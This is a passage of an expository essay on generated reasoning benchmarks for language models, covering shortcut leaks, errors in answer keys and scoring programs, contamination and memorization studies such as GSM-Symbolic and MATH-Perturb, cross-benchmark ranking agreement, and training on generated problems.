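Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the prompt could also explain low scores. GPT-4o, a much older model, scored 52.8 percent with a plain prompt, 75.8 percent with general instructions for causal problems, and 89.4 percent with a prompt that set out the steps and included solved examples. DeepSeek-V3 went from 51.9 to 91.8 percent. Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers, and a low score under those conditions doesn't show that a model can't do the reasoning.

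Some of the difficulty may come from the conventions of the questions. In the example above, the general instructions given to GPT-4o would not settle whether Zimb could occur for some unmentioned reason, while a solved example shows how to treat each rule. The two doctoral students who checked the questions for Chen and colleagues also had practice examples and guidelines, and they averaged 97.75 percent on 200 questions, which took them four hours. A score of 50 percent on a balanced test doesn't necessarily mean random guessing, because giving the same answer to every question of a type also scores exactly 50. Several models in Chen and colleagues' tests did this.

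Prompts don't fully explain why models with reasoning modes scored at chance on CounterBench but above 90 percent on the similar questions in CLadder. Testing the newer models with Chen and colleagues' solved examples would help show whether the wording or the reasoning is at fault.

Surprisingly, the random forest scored 79.1 percent on CounterBench after training only on CLadder, better than every language model that Clarke and colleagues tried. CounterBench must therefore contain surface patterns, some of them shared with CLadder, despite its nonsense words and balanced answers. The open models trained on CLadder also improved, from about 50 percent to between 59 and 72 percent, so some of what a model learns from CLadder carries over. If the commercial models had learned CLadder's patterns in the same way, their CounterBench scores should have risen too. Clarke and colleagues accept that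 these models seem not to use the same features as the forest.

Their more modest claim is correct. A high CLadder score can't by itself show that a model reasons about causes. GPT-5.5's 94.7 percent is better compared with the forest's score, which is eight points lower, than with chance, which is 45 points lower.

### Wrong answers in the key

A leak makes a model look better than it is, while an error in the answer key usually makes it look worse, as with the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles in Apple's study. In other cases, the program records the world correctly but prints a wrong sentence about it.

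*StepGame* (2022) was meant as a harder version of bAbI's task about positions, with questions that take up to ten steps to answer. A story might state that J is above B and B is to the left of K, followed by a question about where J is in relation to K. To get varied language, the researchers paid workers to describe the positions of two objects in pictures. They turned the descriptions into templates and adapted those for one direction to the others by hand.

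Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024), in *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found errors in 14 of the 214 templates. One template produced a sentence with Q to the right of P when the program had recorded P to the right of Q. Another produced "to the right and above" for three different directions, and one mentioned an "Object A" that wasn't in the story.

Fourteen templates sounds like a small problem, but a story with more steps has more sentences and so more chances to include a bad one. In the version without irrelevant sentences, 7.64 percent of one-step stories contain an error. If errors strike each sentence independently, the share of stories with k steps that contain at least one is

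1 − (1 − 0.0764)ᵏ

This matches the real figures closely:

| Steps | Share predicted | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 32.5% |
| 10 | 54.8% | 54.3% |

More than half of the ten-step stories are faulty, which could make long chains seem harder than they are, but the errors lower scores by less than that proportion. *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) used GPT-3 to translate each sentence into a logical statement and a separate solver to compute the answer. On the version with irrelevant sentences, the system scored 92.6 percent on one-step stories and 88.3 percent on ten-step ones. The answer is only a direction, such as "upper left", so one misdescribed step out of ten often leaves it unchanged.

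Yang and colleagues traced 107 wrong answers in 1,000 questions to errors in the data. After Li and colleagues corrected the benchmark, the same approach made two mistakes in 1,000. However, the GPT models that Li and colleagues tested still had trouble combining many steps when working alone, even on the corrected benchmark.

Yang and colleagues also found that 16 of 400 CLUTRR questions about family relations had wrong answers and that two bAbI questions were ambiguous.

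The program that scores the answers can also be at fault. *REASONING GYM* (2025) introduced a large library of generators for training and testing models, partly because benchmarks from internet data often contain errors. *Reasoning Core* (2026) includes an audit of the library's 105 generators, which found several serious defects:

- One task is about the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules. The scoring program converts each answer to a true-or-false value in a way that turns any text at all into "true", so every answer gets full marks, including wrong ones.
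- Another task is to count the rectangles in a drawing. The recorded answer is the number that the program drew, which can differ from the number a reader can find in the finished picture.
- In a task about dates, the end date in the question can differ from the one that the program used to compute the answer.

In the last two, the program calculated correctly from its own record, but the question presented something else.

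Researchers also generate new versions of existing questions, for example by changing the numbers in a mathematics problem and writing a short program to compute the new answer. *RePro* (2026) examined the failures of one such method, VarBench. Some of its programs didn't run, and others gave a wrong answer without any error message. Some new problems also broke an unstated condition of the original. For example, a word problem might end up with 2.5 people.

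### How to check a generator

A partial-input baseline is the easiest test for leaks, and it would have revealed the one in RAVEN before release. The baseline should be a model trained on the partial questions, since a general language model may never have been trained on examples of the pattern.

A simple classifier run on the full question can reveal leaks. Clarke and colleagues recommend reporting the classifier's score alongside those of language models whenever a dataset is public. Its features need to include both words and relations between numbers. A high score shows that a shortcut exists, but not that language models use it, so Pacchiardi and colleagues compared the models' accuracy on questions their classifiers got right and questions they got wrong. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did somewhat better on the questions the classifiers got right, but the researchers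 called the evidence inconclusive, partly because those questions may just be easier.

Changing the sampling method, as Zhang and colleagues did, is a stronger test of a model trained on a generator's output because it can reveal reliance on a pattern that nobody has identified.

Chance accuracy is the right baseline for a deletion test only if the remaining text gives no information about the answer. Otherwise, the researcher has to estimate how well a careful guesser would do with the remaining text, or train a simple classifier on the shortened questions.

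Researchers can find wrong answers by using a solver to work out each answer from the finished text, but the solver must be independent of the generator. Li and colleagues' solver matches each sentence to a list of templates, so with the original faulty list it would have produced the same wrong answers. GPT-3's answers revealed the errors because they followed the ordinary meaning of the sentences. A scoring program needs a separate test, which can be as simple as running it on some obviously wrong answers.

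QMFOL has a built-in solver check. A language model translates each English question back into logic, and if the theorem prover then doesn't reach the intended answer, Zheng and colleagues' system rewrites the question until it does. This filters out wording the language model can't translate, which may make the questions easier to read than ordinary text.

The check also does not catch leaks. In QMFOL's basic recipe, a true conclusion is stated as a rule ("Every fried food is popular") and a false one as an exception ("Some fried food is not popular"). A model trained on enough of these questions could learn to tell true from false by the form of the conclusion, even though every answer in the key is correct.

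## Do freshly generated questions rule out memorization?

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions, or near copies of them, in a model's training data. Language models learn from huge amounts of internet text, including many copies of popular benchmarks, so a model may get a question right because it has already seen the answer. GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 school arithmetic problems from 2021, is an obvious candidate for contamination. Other researchers later wrote GSM1K, a set of new problems similar in style and difficulty. *InfoSynth* (Garg, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites drops in accuracy of up to 8 percent on GSM1K as a sign of contamination.

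Freshly generated questions may not rule out memorization, because a question written after a model has finished training can still be very similar to old ones.

### What a model can remember

Suppose a template reads "[Name] buys [a] boxes of [b] pencils and finds [c] more in a drawer. How many pencils is that?" With 20 names and 50 possible values for each number, the generator can produce

20 × 50 × 50 × 50 = 2,500,000

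instances, but they all have the same solution, a × b + c. A model that has seen some of them in training may have learned any of these:

- **The instance.** Anna's 12 boxes of 8 pencils and 5 loose ones make 101.
- **The template with its solution.** When a question has this wording, multiply the first two numbers and add the third.
- **The generator's habits.** For example, the numbers always appear in the order in which the solution uses them, and a question never includes a number it doesn't need.

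New questions from the same template only rule out the possibility that a model remembers a particular question. It may still remember how to solve the template. That isn't necessarily a fault, since a child who learns when to multiply and add has learned some arithmetic. It becomes a problem when the model applies the solution because the wording is familiar, whether or not the solution fits. General answering habits are harder to detect because they can span every template a generator has. Clarke and colleagues suspect that leading models have learned such patterns from CLadder.

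### How new are the questions?

*DyVal* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed generating new questions for every test. For arithmetic questions, the program builds a tree with random numbers from 1 to 10 at the bottom and, at each point above them, an operation such as adding the values below it. It then describes the tree in sentences like "The value of A is 5" and asks for the value at the top. Other DyVal tasks cover logic and routes through networks.

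If there are k operations to choose from and n possible starting numbers, a tree with m operations and s starting numbers can take

kᵐ × nˢ

forms, and the chance that two trees are identical is 1 divided by this number. Here are the results for DyVal's four difficulty levels, with k = 6 and n = 10:

| Level | Operations | Starting numbers | Possible trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 600 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.2 million |
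| 3 | 4 | 9 | 1.3 trillion |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 28 trillion |

Zhu and colleagues give the chance of a match at the hardest level as about 10⁻¹⁵. Their formula gives about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, but both are negligible. At the easiest level, however, a test of 500 questions draws on only 600 trees, ignoring differences in wording. The formula also covers only whether individual questions repeat, and a single method, working upward from the bottom of the tree, solves all 28 trillion trees at the hardest level.

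GPT-4 did best in the 2023 DyVal tests. Three models that had done well on existing benchmarks (phi-1.5, WizardMath-13B and Xwin-13B) scored zero on every task, and Zhu and colleagues suggested that contamination or poor training data was the reason. But some of the tasks have only two possible answers, so a model that guessed should have scored about 50 percent on those. More likely, the three models didn't put their answers between the special brackets that the scoring program required.

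### GSM-Symbolic: the same problems with new numbers

In the best-known test of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K's test set into templates. They marked the names and numbers that could change, set a range for each number, and added conditions, such as that the answer must be a whole number. They generated 50 versions of each question, making 50 tests of 100 questions, and ran 25 models on them with eight solved examples in each prompt.

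They also made harder versions by adding one or two clauses to the templates. For example, a question about the price of a phone call might gain a lower rate for long calls. In another set, called NoOp, they added a sentence that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant sentence |
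|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Of the 25 models, 22 scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, though the strongest models lost little. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Scores also varied among the 50 tests. Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst results were about 15 points apart, although the questions required the same steps in every test.

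Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions had leaked into training data. They also hypothesized that current language models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

### Is the drop real?

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, reanalyzed the published scores. They argued that the variation among the 50 tests is no surprise. If a model has an 80 percent chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of

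√(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points,

so scores from 72 to 88 would be normal. The models' scores actually varied a little less than this.

They then tested whether each model's scores on the original and new questions differed significantly, meaning by more than chance would usually produce. For 21 of the 25 models, they found no significant difference. Gemma 7B, Phi-2 and one Mistral model did significantly worse on the new questions, and the basic version of Llama 3 8B did significantly better.

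Two of these four results are doubtful. In Apple's table, the basic and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B have identical scores and standard deviations on the new questions, although they scored 50 and 33 percent respectively on the originals. The same is true of the two versions of Llama 3 8B. This looks like a copying error, which would leave only the results for Phi-2 and the Mistral model.

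However, a drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real. The generator can produce any number of new versions, but there are only 100 originals to compare them with. A score of 85 percent on those originals has a margin of error of about 7 points, so this test would usually miss a real drop of 5. Ivanova and colleagues found weak evidence of an overall decline when they compared groups of seven unrelated models.

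Larger numbers, rather than memorization, could also explain a decline, because they lead to more arithmetic mistakes. In the one template that the Apple paper shows in full, the original question has a total of 62 toys, but the generator picks totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations in this question right 82.1 percent of the time with Apple's ranges and 86.6 percent with ranges closer to the original. That difference of 4.5 points is most of the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was less than one point.

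Apple's researchers had considered this and concluded that the numbers were still small enough for the models to handle. When they checked the equations that Gemma 2 9B wrote in its answers, 98.9 percent were correct on GSM8K and 98.3 percent on the new questions. But this small difference grows over several steps. At those rates, all the equations in a four-equation solution would be correct 95.7 percent of the time on GSM8K and 93.4 percent on the new questions, which could explain about 2 of the 8 points the model lost.

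Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models with a method that allows some templates to be harder than others. Eight models showed a significant change in accuracy. They also confirmed that, across the whole dataset, the new questions contain larger numbers than the originals. After they corrected for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

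The researchers then reworded the solved examples in the prompt. For five of the eight models, the drop in accuracy was no longer significant with any of the four new formats. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models for which the researchers found no explanation for the drop with the original prompt other than learned patterns. Even then, they couldn't rule out that these models are just very sensitive to prompt format.

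In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that the statistical objections assume a different idea of reasoning than theirs. They compare a model to a student who can do all grade-school problems and no high-school ones, and who therefore scores 50 percent every time on a test with ten of each. They argue that someone who understands a problem should likewise solve every version of it. They accept that their results aren't statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

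Their standard is reasonable for an ideal reasoner, and the models clearly don't meet it, but that isn't evidence of memorization. If a model solves every version of a problem 80 percent of the time, whether or not it has seen the problem before, it will fail 20 percent of the new versions of problems it has solved. Only higher accuracy on the originals than on equally hard new versions would suggest that the model remembers the originals.

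### An irrelevant sentence

The effect of the irrelevant sentence is much larger, and Ivanova and colleagues found it significant for every model. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the extra sentence generally didn't help, though it helped some of the weaker models a lot.

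A model may have learned to use every number it is given, because almost every number in a school arithmetic problem is needed to solve it.

Another explanation is that some of the sentences aren't clearly irrelevant. One of Apple's questions asks how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". Two OpenAI models left out the donated items. This doesn't match the answer key, but it isn't an absurd way to read the question.

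*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of this explanation. Apple hadn't released its NoOp questions, so the experimenters had Claude Opus 4.6 write 945 new ones. The accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped on these much as Apple had found. The experimenters then used GPT-5.5 to check whether each added sentence was irrelevant, and only 117 questions passed. On those, accuracy dropped by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

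The GPT-4o version tested was the one current when Apple's study came out, so its better result came from the choice of questions, not from improvements in the model. But a sentence that misleads one language model is likely to mislead another, so GPT-5.5 may have filtered out the questions that reveal the weakness. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, 36 percent of the questions were kept instead of 12, and the drop was still close to zero, but Claude is a language model too. People's answers to the discarded questions would be a better guide. If most people left the five small kiwis in the total, a model that subtracted them would be making a real mistake.

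### Changing the method

Changing only the numbers in a problem can't show whether a model has memorized a template with its solution, because the memorized solution still works. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) therefore had 12 doctoral students edit 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, in two ways. The original method still works after a simple edit but fails after a hard edit, which changes about as little of the text.

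In one original problem, three of the ten people at a round table are chosen at random to give a presentation, and the question is how likely they are to be sitting in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the edited version, the three present in order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, and the two neighbors can speak in either order, so 20 of the 720 possible orders qualify and the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the edited version wrong in half of 20 attempts, and about 30 percent of its mistakes came from treating the question as the original one.

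| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

The hard edits were meant to make the problems harder, so the fall in the last column doesn't measure memorization. The wrong answers are better evidence of it. Huang and colleagues read 20 of each model's mistakes and attributed 40 percent of o1-mini's and 25 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorization, such as using the old method or giving the old answer. These are small samples from 2024 models, and current models may not make the same mistakes as often.

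The study also includes a clear case of a model remembering specific problems. MATH has a training part, which developers may use, and a test part. MetaMath-13B, an older open model, scored 32 percent on the original training problems and 5 percent on the original test problems. After simple edits to the problems, it scored 7 and 8 percent, so nearly all of its advantage on the training problems disappeared.

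Other researchers automatically change the method needed to solve a problem. *ReverseMath* (2026) describes a way to hide one of the numbers in a problem, supply the original answer, and ask for the hidden number. The pencil question would become "Anna buys some boxes of 8 pencils, finds 5 more and has 101. How many boxes did she buy?" The solver now has to subtract and divide. *MatheMagic* (2025) introduces a benchmark in which models must follow false mathematical rules generated at test time, so remembering the real rules doesn't help.

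Measuring how new a question's text is would miss the difference between these changes and a simple change of numbers. Garg and colleagues convert each question into a point in space, so that similar texts are close together, and define the novelty of a new dataset as

∫ q(x) log(q(x) / p(x)) dx

where p is the density of the old questions around the point x and q is the density of the new ones. The value is high when the new questions are in places with few old ones. MATH-Perturb's hard edits would score low. When Huang and colleagues used each edited problem to search for the most similar original, the right one almost always came first, yet the old method no longer worked. A familiar calculation in an unusual story could score high. Garg and colleagues themselves note that their work doesn't directly address how to make a benchmark free of contamination.

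### Memorizing and learning at the same time

In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied memorization while controlling what the models learned. They used knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. For example, Anna says, "Ben is a knave," and Ben says, "We are both knights." If Ben were a knight, both would be knights, and Anna's statement would be false, which is impossible for a knight. So Ben is a knave and Anna is a knight.

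Their generator can also change one statement in a puzzle and compute the new answer. If Ben instead says, "At least one of us is a knave," then Ben is the knight and Anna is the knave. A model that has memorized the first puzzle may give the old answer.

Xie and colleagues define a memorization score as

accuracy × (1 − consistency)

where consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after a small change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles but only 40 of those after the change, the score is 0.9 × (1 − 40/90) = 0.5.

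A score above zero doesn't prove memorization. A model that has memorized nothing and has a 50% chance of solving any puzzle will score 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. So it matters that Xie and colleagues also computed the score on puzzles the models hadn't trained on, where it was generally lower.

GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B were fine-tuned on 1,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles of each size from three to eight people. GPT-4o mini then solved nearly all its training puzzles. Memorization scores reached about 0.5 on the training puzzles with eight people. Changing a statement usually caused more errors than changing the names or the order of the statements. But when the rules were reversed so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, the models got almost everything wrong.

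The models had also learned something they could use on new puzzles. Training on puzzles of one size generally improved accuracy on other sizes. After GPT-4o mini trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no explanations, it solved 52 percent of new ones, compared with almost none before. Eight people can be knights or knaves in 256 ways, so guessing would succeed about 0.4 percent of the time. There are about 10²⁴ possible eight-person puzzles, so the model can't have seen more than a tiny fraction of them.

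As training continued, the memorization score rose, but the models failed changed versions of a smaller share of the puzzles they had solved. This can happen because the models were solving more puzzles overall. For example, a model might at first solve 40 puzzles and fail changed versions of 30 of them (75 percent), then later solve 95 and fail changed versions of 50 (53 percent). So a model that has memorized test questions may still be able to solve new ones, and evidence of contamination doesn't show that it can't reason.

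The new puzzles still came from the same generator, so the models may also have learned some of the statistical patterns in its output, as BERT did with Zhang and colleagues' logic problems.

### Questions about invented things

PrOntoQA's invented words keep a model from relying on facts it already knows. *STRESSEVAL* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does the same for some of its questions by making up the things they ask about, such as subscription plans.

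The process starts with questions that GPT-5.2 got wrong on existing benchmarks. A language model works out which step failed and why, such as comparing a monthly price with a yearly one. It then invents a table of plans with the same difficulty and writes a new question about it. If plan P1 costs $12 a month and plan P2 costs $120 a year, a model that skips the conversion will wrongly choose P1 as the cheaper plan. Two automated reviewers check that the question has an answer and contains the intended difficulty.

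The invented names stop a model from using remembered facts, but it can still use a remembered method. StressEval also lacks a main advantage of bAbI and CLEVR, an answer key computed from a world state. Instead, language models write and check its tables, questions and answers. The process uses GPT-5.2 throughout, so the key depends on a model that had failed on similar questions. Starting from GPT-5.2's failures may also make the test harder for GPT-5.2 than for a model that fails in other ways, which matters for ranking models.

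StressEval's other questions keep the original text unchanged, but their answers depend on a fact it leaves out, such as the maximum channel bandwidth of Wi-Fi 7. To answer them, a model needs to recall that fact from memory.

### Should generators be private?

Anyone with a public generator can train a model on its output until the model has learned every template. Keeping a test's random choices secret protects only that test's specific questions. A private generator offers more protection, because developers can't see the templates or study regularities in how the program generates questions. GSM1K's questions have also been kept private.

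A private generator protects less against memorization the more it is used. Testing a company's model usually means sending the questions to the company's computers, and a few dozen versions of one question are enough to work out its template. The generator therefore needs new templates from time to time, and these must be as hard as the old ones for scores to be comparable.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Apple released the main GSM-Symbolic questions, so Długosz and colleagues could show that their numbers were larger than in the originals. It didn't release the NoOp questions, so nobody outside the company can count how many are ambiguous, and the results in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* can't settle whether Apple's own sentences were at fault. Because the REASONING GYM library is public, an audit was able to find a scoring program in it that accepted any answer.

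A reasonable compromise is to keep a generator private while its scores are in use but let independent researchers inspect it, then publish the program and all its questions when a new version replaces it. The models' answers to each question should be public too. Without them, Ivanova and colleagues had to work from averages. Until outsiders can check the questions, they can't tell whether a surprising drop in scores comes from the model or from the test.

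## Does success on a generated test carry over to other tasks?

A generated test can have fresh questions, a correct answer key and no known shortcuts, and still measure a skill that isn't useful for any other task. Researchers have checked for this problem by giving human-written questions to models trained on generated ones, comparing how generated and ordinary tests rank the same methods, and training language models on generated problems to see whether they improve at anything else.

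### Questions that people wrote

In 2017 Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues created CLEVR-Humans by paying workers to write questions about CLEVR's pictures. The pictures come from the same generator, so any drop in accuracy comes from the questions. People use words and ideas that CLEVR's templates lack. Someone might ask for the shape of the object farthest to the right, or whether all the balls are small, but CLEVR's programs have no function for "farthest" or "all".

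The researchers' system answered about 95 percent of the generated questions correctly, but little more than half of the ones people wrote. The system and FiLM both improved after extra training on some of the human-written questions, so part of what they lacked was vocabulary, which they could learn from examples. Even then, both scored much lower on these questions than on generated ones.

NLVR, a 2017 dataset by Alane Suhr and colleagues, pairs generated pictures of colored shapes with sentences that people wrote, and the model must decide whether each sentence is true. The pictures are about as simple as ShapeWorld's, but the models of the time did only slightly better than always giving the more common answer. However, NLVR has only a few thousand different sentences, while each of the first ShapeWorld models trained on 640,000 instances, so the low scores may reflect too little training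 data as well as harder language.

### Do two tests favor the same methods?

A model trained on CLEVR may fail on human questions, but CLEVR could still be useful if the methods that do best on it also do best elsewhere. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, introduced a measure of this called *concurrence*. They train and test each method separately on each benchmark, then check whether the scores go together:

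concurrence(B₁, B₂) = corr(P₁, P₂)

P₁ is a method's score after training and testing on benchmark B₁, P₂ is its score after training and testing on B₂, and corr is a correlation over all the methods. One of the two correlations they use is Kendall's τ, which compares the methods in pairs:

τ = (pairs in the same order on both benchmarks − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Here are the percentages of exactly correct answers for four of their methods on SQuAD and on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles.

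| Method | SQuAD | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|
| RaSoR | 64.9 | 44.7 |
| BiDAF | 67.4 | 43.5 |
| BERT (base) | 81.5 | 52.6 |
| SpanBERT (large) | 88.7 | 59.1 |

Four methods make six pairs. Only RaSoR and BiDAF change places, so five pairs keep their order, one reverses, and τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Liu and colleagues treat a τ above 0.8 as high. With 20 methods, which make 190 pairs, a τ of 0.8 means 171 pairs are in the same order in both rankings.

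The comparison covered 20 methods from 2016 to 2020 on 32 benchmarks. Half of the methods used *pretraining*, in which a model first learns from a large amount of ordinary text. Results on the human-written benchmarks mostly agreed. SQuAD's τ was 0.87 with NewsQA, 0.92 with HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, and 0.77 with DROP, which requires arithmetic.

Methods often ranked differently on the bAbI tasks than on SQuAD. With 900 training questions per task, most methods scored close to either 100 percent or chance. On the task with two supporting facts, BiDAF++, a method without pretraining, scored 100 percent and the pretrained model RoBERTa-large scored 39. On SQuAD they scored 69 and 87. With 9,000 training questions, nearly all the methods scored 100 percent on most tasks, so those tasks could not be used to rank them.

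### Nonsense that ranks methods well

Liu and colleagues then built their own generated benchmarks to find out what makes the rankings agree. In one, called FuzzySyntheticQA, each passage is 150 words picked at random. To make a question, a program copies a few neighboring words from the passage, blanks out one of them, replaces some of the rest with related words, drops others and shuffles the order slightly. The model has to find the missing word in the passage.

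The test made of random words ranked the methods without pretraining much as SQuAD did, because both tests reward matching a question to similar words in a passage. Its ranking of the pretrained methods agreed poorly with SQuAD's, and RoBERTa-large scored under 1 percent. When real Wikipedia paragraphs replaced the random words, the rank correlation with SQuAD (τ) over all the methods was still −0.19.

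Each passage in their other benchmark, WikidataSyntheticQA, is a string of 50 facts from a database, such as "Mae Jemison birthplace Decatur", and each question is one of those facts with a part missing. The question can use other names for the same things, such as "The River City" for Decatur, or a broader term, such as "space agency" for NASA. The benchmark's ranking of methods agreed well with SQuAD's, both for methods with pretraining and for those without. RaSoR was worst on both benchmarks and the largest ALBERT model was best on both. Without the alternative names, every method scored close to 100 percent on WikidataSyntheticQA.

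So a test doesn't need to look like ordinary English to pick out better methods. bAbI's stories are much closer to English than strings of database facts, but they were less useful for this. But high concurrence with SQuAD isn't evidence that a test measures reasoning, because answering a SQuAD question often consists mostly of finding the sentence that matches it. bAbI's tasks were meant to detect specific faults, and a task that every good method passes can still do that.

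### New mixtures of old bAbI tasks

In *Dyna-bAbI*, Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2021) asked whether bAbI's world could produce a better test. The original generator has a fixed script for each task, and changing a task means changing code. The team rewrote the generator so that a settings file controls which events, kinds of sentence and questions can appear together.

One test of compositional generalization trains models on the original bAbI tasks and tests them on mixtures of those tasks, much as SCAN tests models on held-out commands. In one original task, people pick up and carry objects. Another uses pronouns, but only in stories where people just move around. A new story can combine the two, as in "John picked up the apple. Then he went to the garden. Where is the apple?" The table gives accuracy in percent for mixtures of seven tasks.

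| Model | Original tasks | New mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent Entity Network | 96.8 | 22.2 |
| STM, the best bAbI network of the time | 99.4 | 26.7 |
| BiDAF | 100.0 | 30.5 |
| RoBERTa | 100.0 | 57.7 |
| T5 | 99.8 | 62.7 |

The first two networks, which were designed for bAbI, did worst. One of them, the Recurrent Entity Network, had been the first to pass all twenty original tasks. RoBERTa and T5 are pretrained. Of the 20 methods from Liu and colleagues' study, the largest ALBERT model did best on the mixtures, scoring 80 percent. Mixtures of only two tasks were much easier, and BiDAF, RoBERTa and T5 all scored 97 percent or more on them.

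Many errors involved one person giving something to another. If Jeff hands Daniel the milk, they must be in the same place, but the original task about giving never asks where anyone is. On mixture questions that need two facts, RoBERTa scored 73 percent overall but 7 percent when one of the facts was about giving.

Tamari and colleagues tried two ways of improving the training data. They added questions about locations to the original stories, which increased the data from 63,000 to 190,000 questions and raised T5's score on the seven-task mixtures to 71.6 percent. They also generated 17,000 more varied questions, still without the combinations reserved for the test, and T5 scored 95.8 percent. Variety helped far more than quantity, as it did with COGS. On mixtures of twelve tasks, the varied data raised T5's score from 67.4 to only 84.8 percent.

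Even then T5's answers were inconsistent. For one story, it correctly answered "bathroom" to "Where is Bill?" but answered "maybe" to "Is Bill in the bathroom?" The researchers asked it 446 questions in both forms. In 145 cases it named the right place but failed to confirm it.

The ranking of methods on the mixtures was also closer to their ranking on SQuAD. τ with SQuAD was 0.78 for the mixtures, compared with −0.35 to 0.03 for the seven original tasks. But much of this agreement comes from the gap between methods with and without pretraining. Of the 20 methods, 19 have scores on the mixtures, and each of the ten pretrained methods beat all nine others on both tests. Those 90 of the 171 pairs would give a τ of about 0.53 even if the order within each group were random. Within the groups, τ calculated from the published scores is 0.64 for the pretrained methods and 0.39 for the others.

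The mixtures therefore showed that pretraining helps, which the original tasks had hidden. They are less reliable for choosing between two similar methods.

### Training on generated problems

Since 2025 many researchers have used generators mainly for training. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model tries a problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Generators suit this method well because they supply endless problems that a program can check.

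Several studies have reported gains on competition mathematics after training models on a few kinds of puzzle. One of them, *Logic-RL* (2025), used only knights-and-knaves puzzles, the kind Xie and colleagues used to study memorization.

*REASONING GYM* describes similar experiments with a much larger library. The experiments trained two small open models, each with 3 billion parameters, on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems. The table gives the models' scores on two ordinary mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

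| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MATH before | MATH after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1 | 77.6 | 45.1 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 76.2 | 76.7 | 48.5 | 58.2 |

The GSM8K gains could easily be chance, since each is less than half the standard error of the scores, though the paper calls them "modest but consistent". On MATH, Llama's gain is also too small to be sure of, and only Qwen's gain of 9.7 points is clearly real.

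Training on one category of problem often helped with others. Training Qwen on algorithmic problems raised its accuracy from 23.8 to 52.9 percent on algebra and from 0.8 to 23.2 percent on geometry. Training it on algebra or games slightly lowered its scores on ARC puzzles, which are about patterns in colored grids.

These comparisons don't control for formatting. The training also rewarded the model for putting its answer in the required format, and the researchers attribute part of the early rise in reward to this. A scoring program may miss a correct answer in the wrong format, so some of the improvement could come from formatting. Training a second copy of the model with rewards for format alone would have shown how much.

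### Generators that a language model wrote

Writing generators by hand takes time, so in *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write them. They started from about 100 topics, such as "graph coloring" and "date calculation", and asked for eight generators on each. Every generator includes a program that checks answers. After removing faulty, trivial and impossible generators, they had 418 left, which they used to make 16,000 training problems for a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

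| Benchmark | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard, 23 reasoning tasks | 65.9 | 75.2 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard, harder versions of them | 11.2 | 14.3 |
| GSM8K | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 9.8 | 14.0 |

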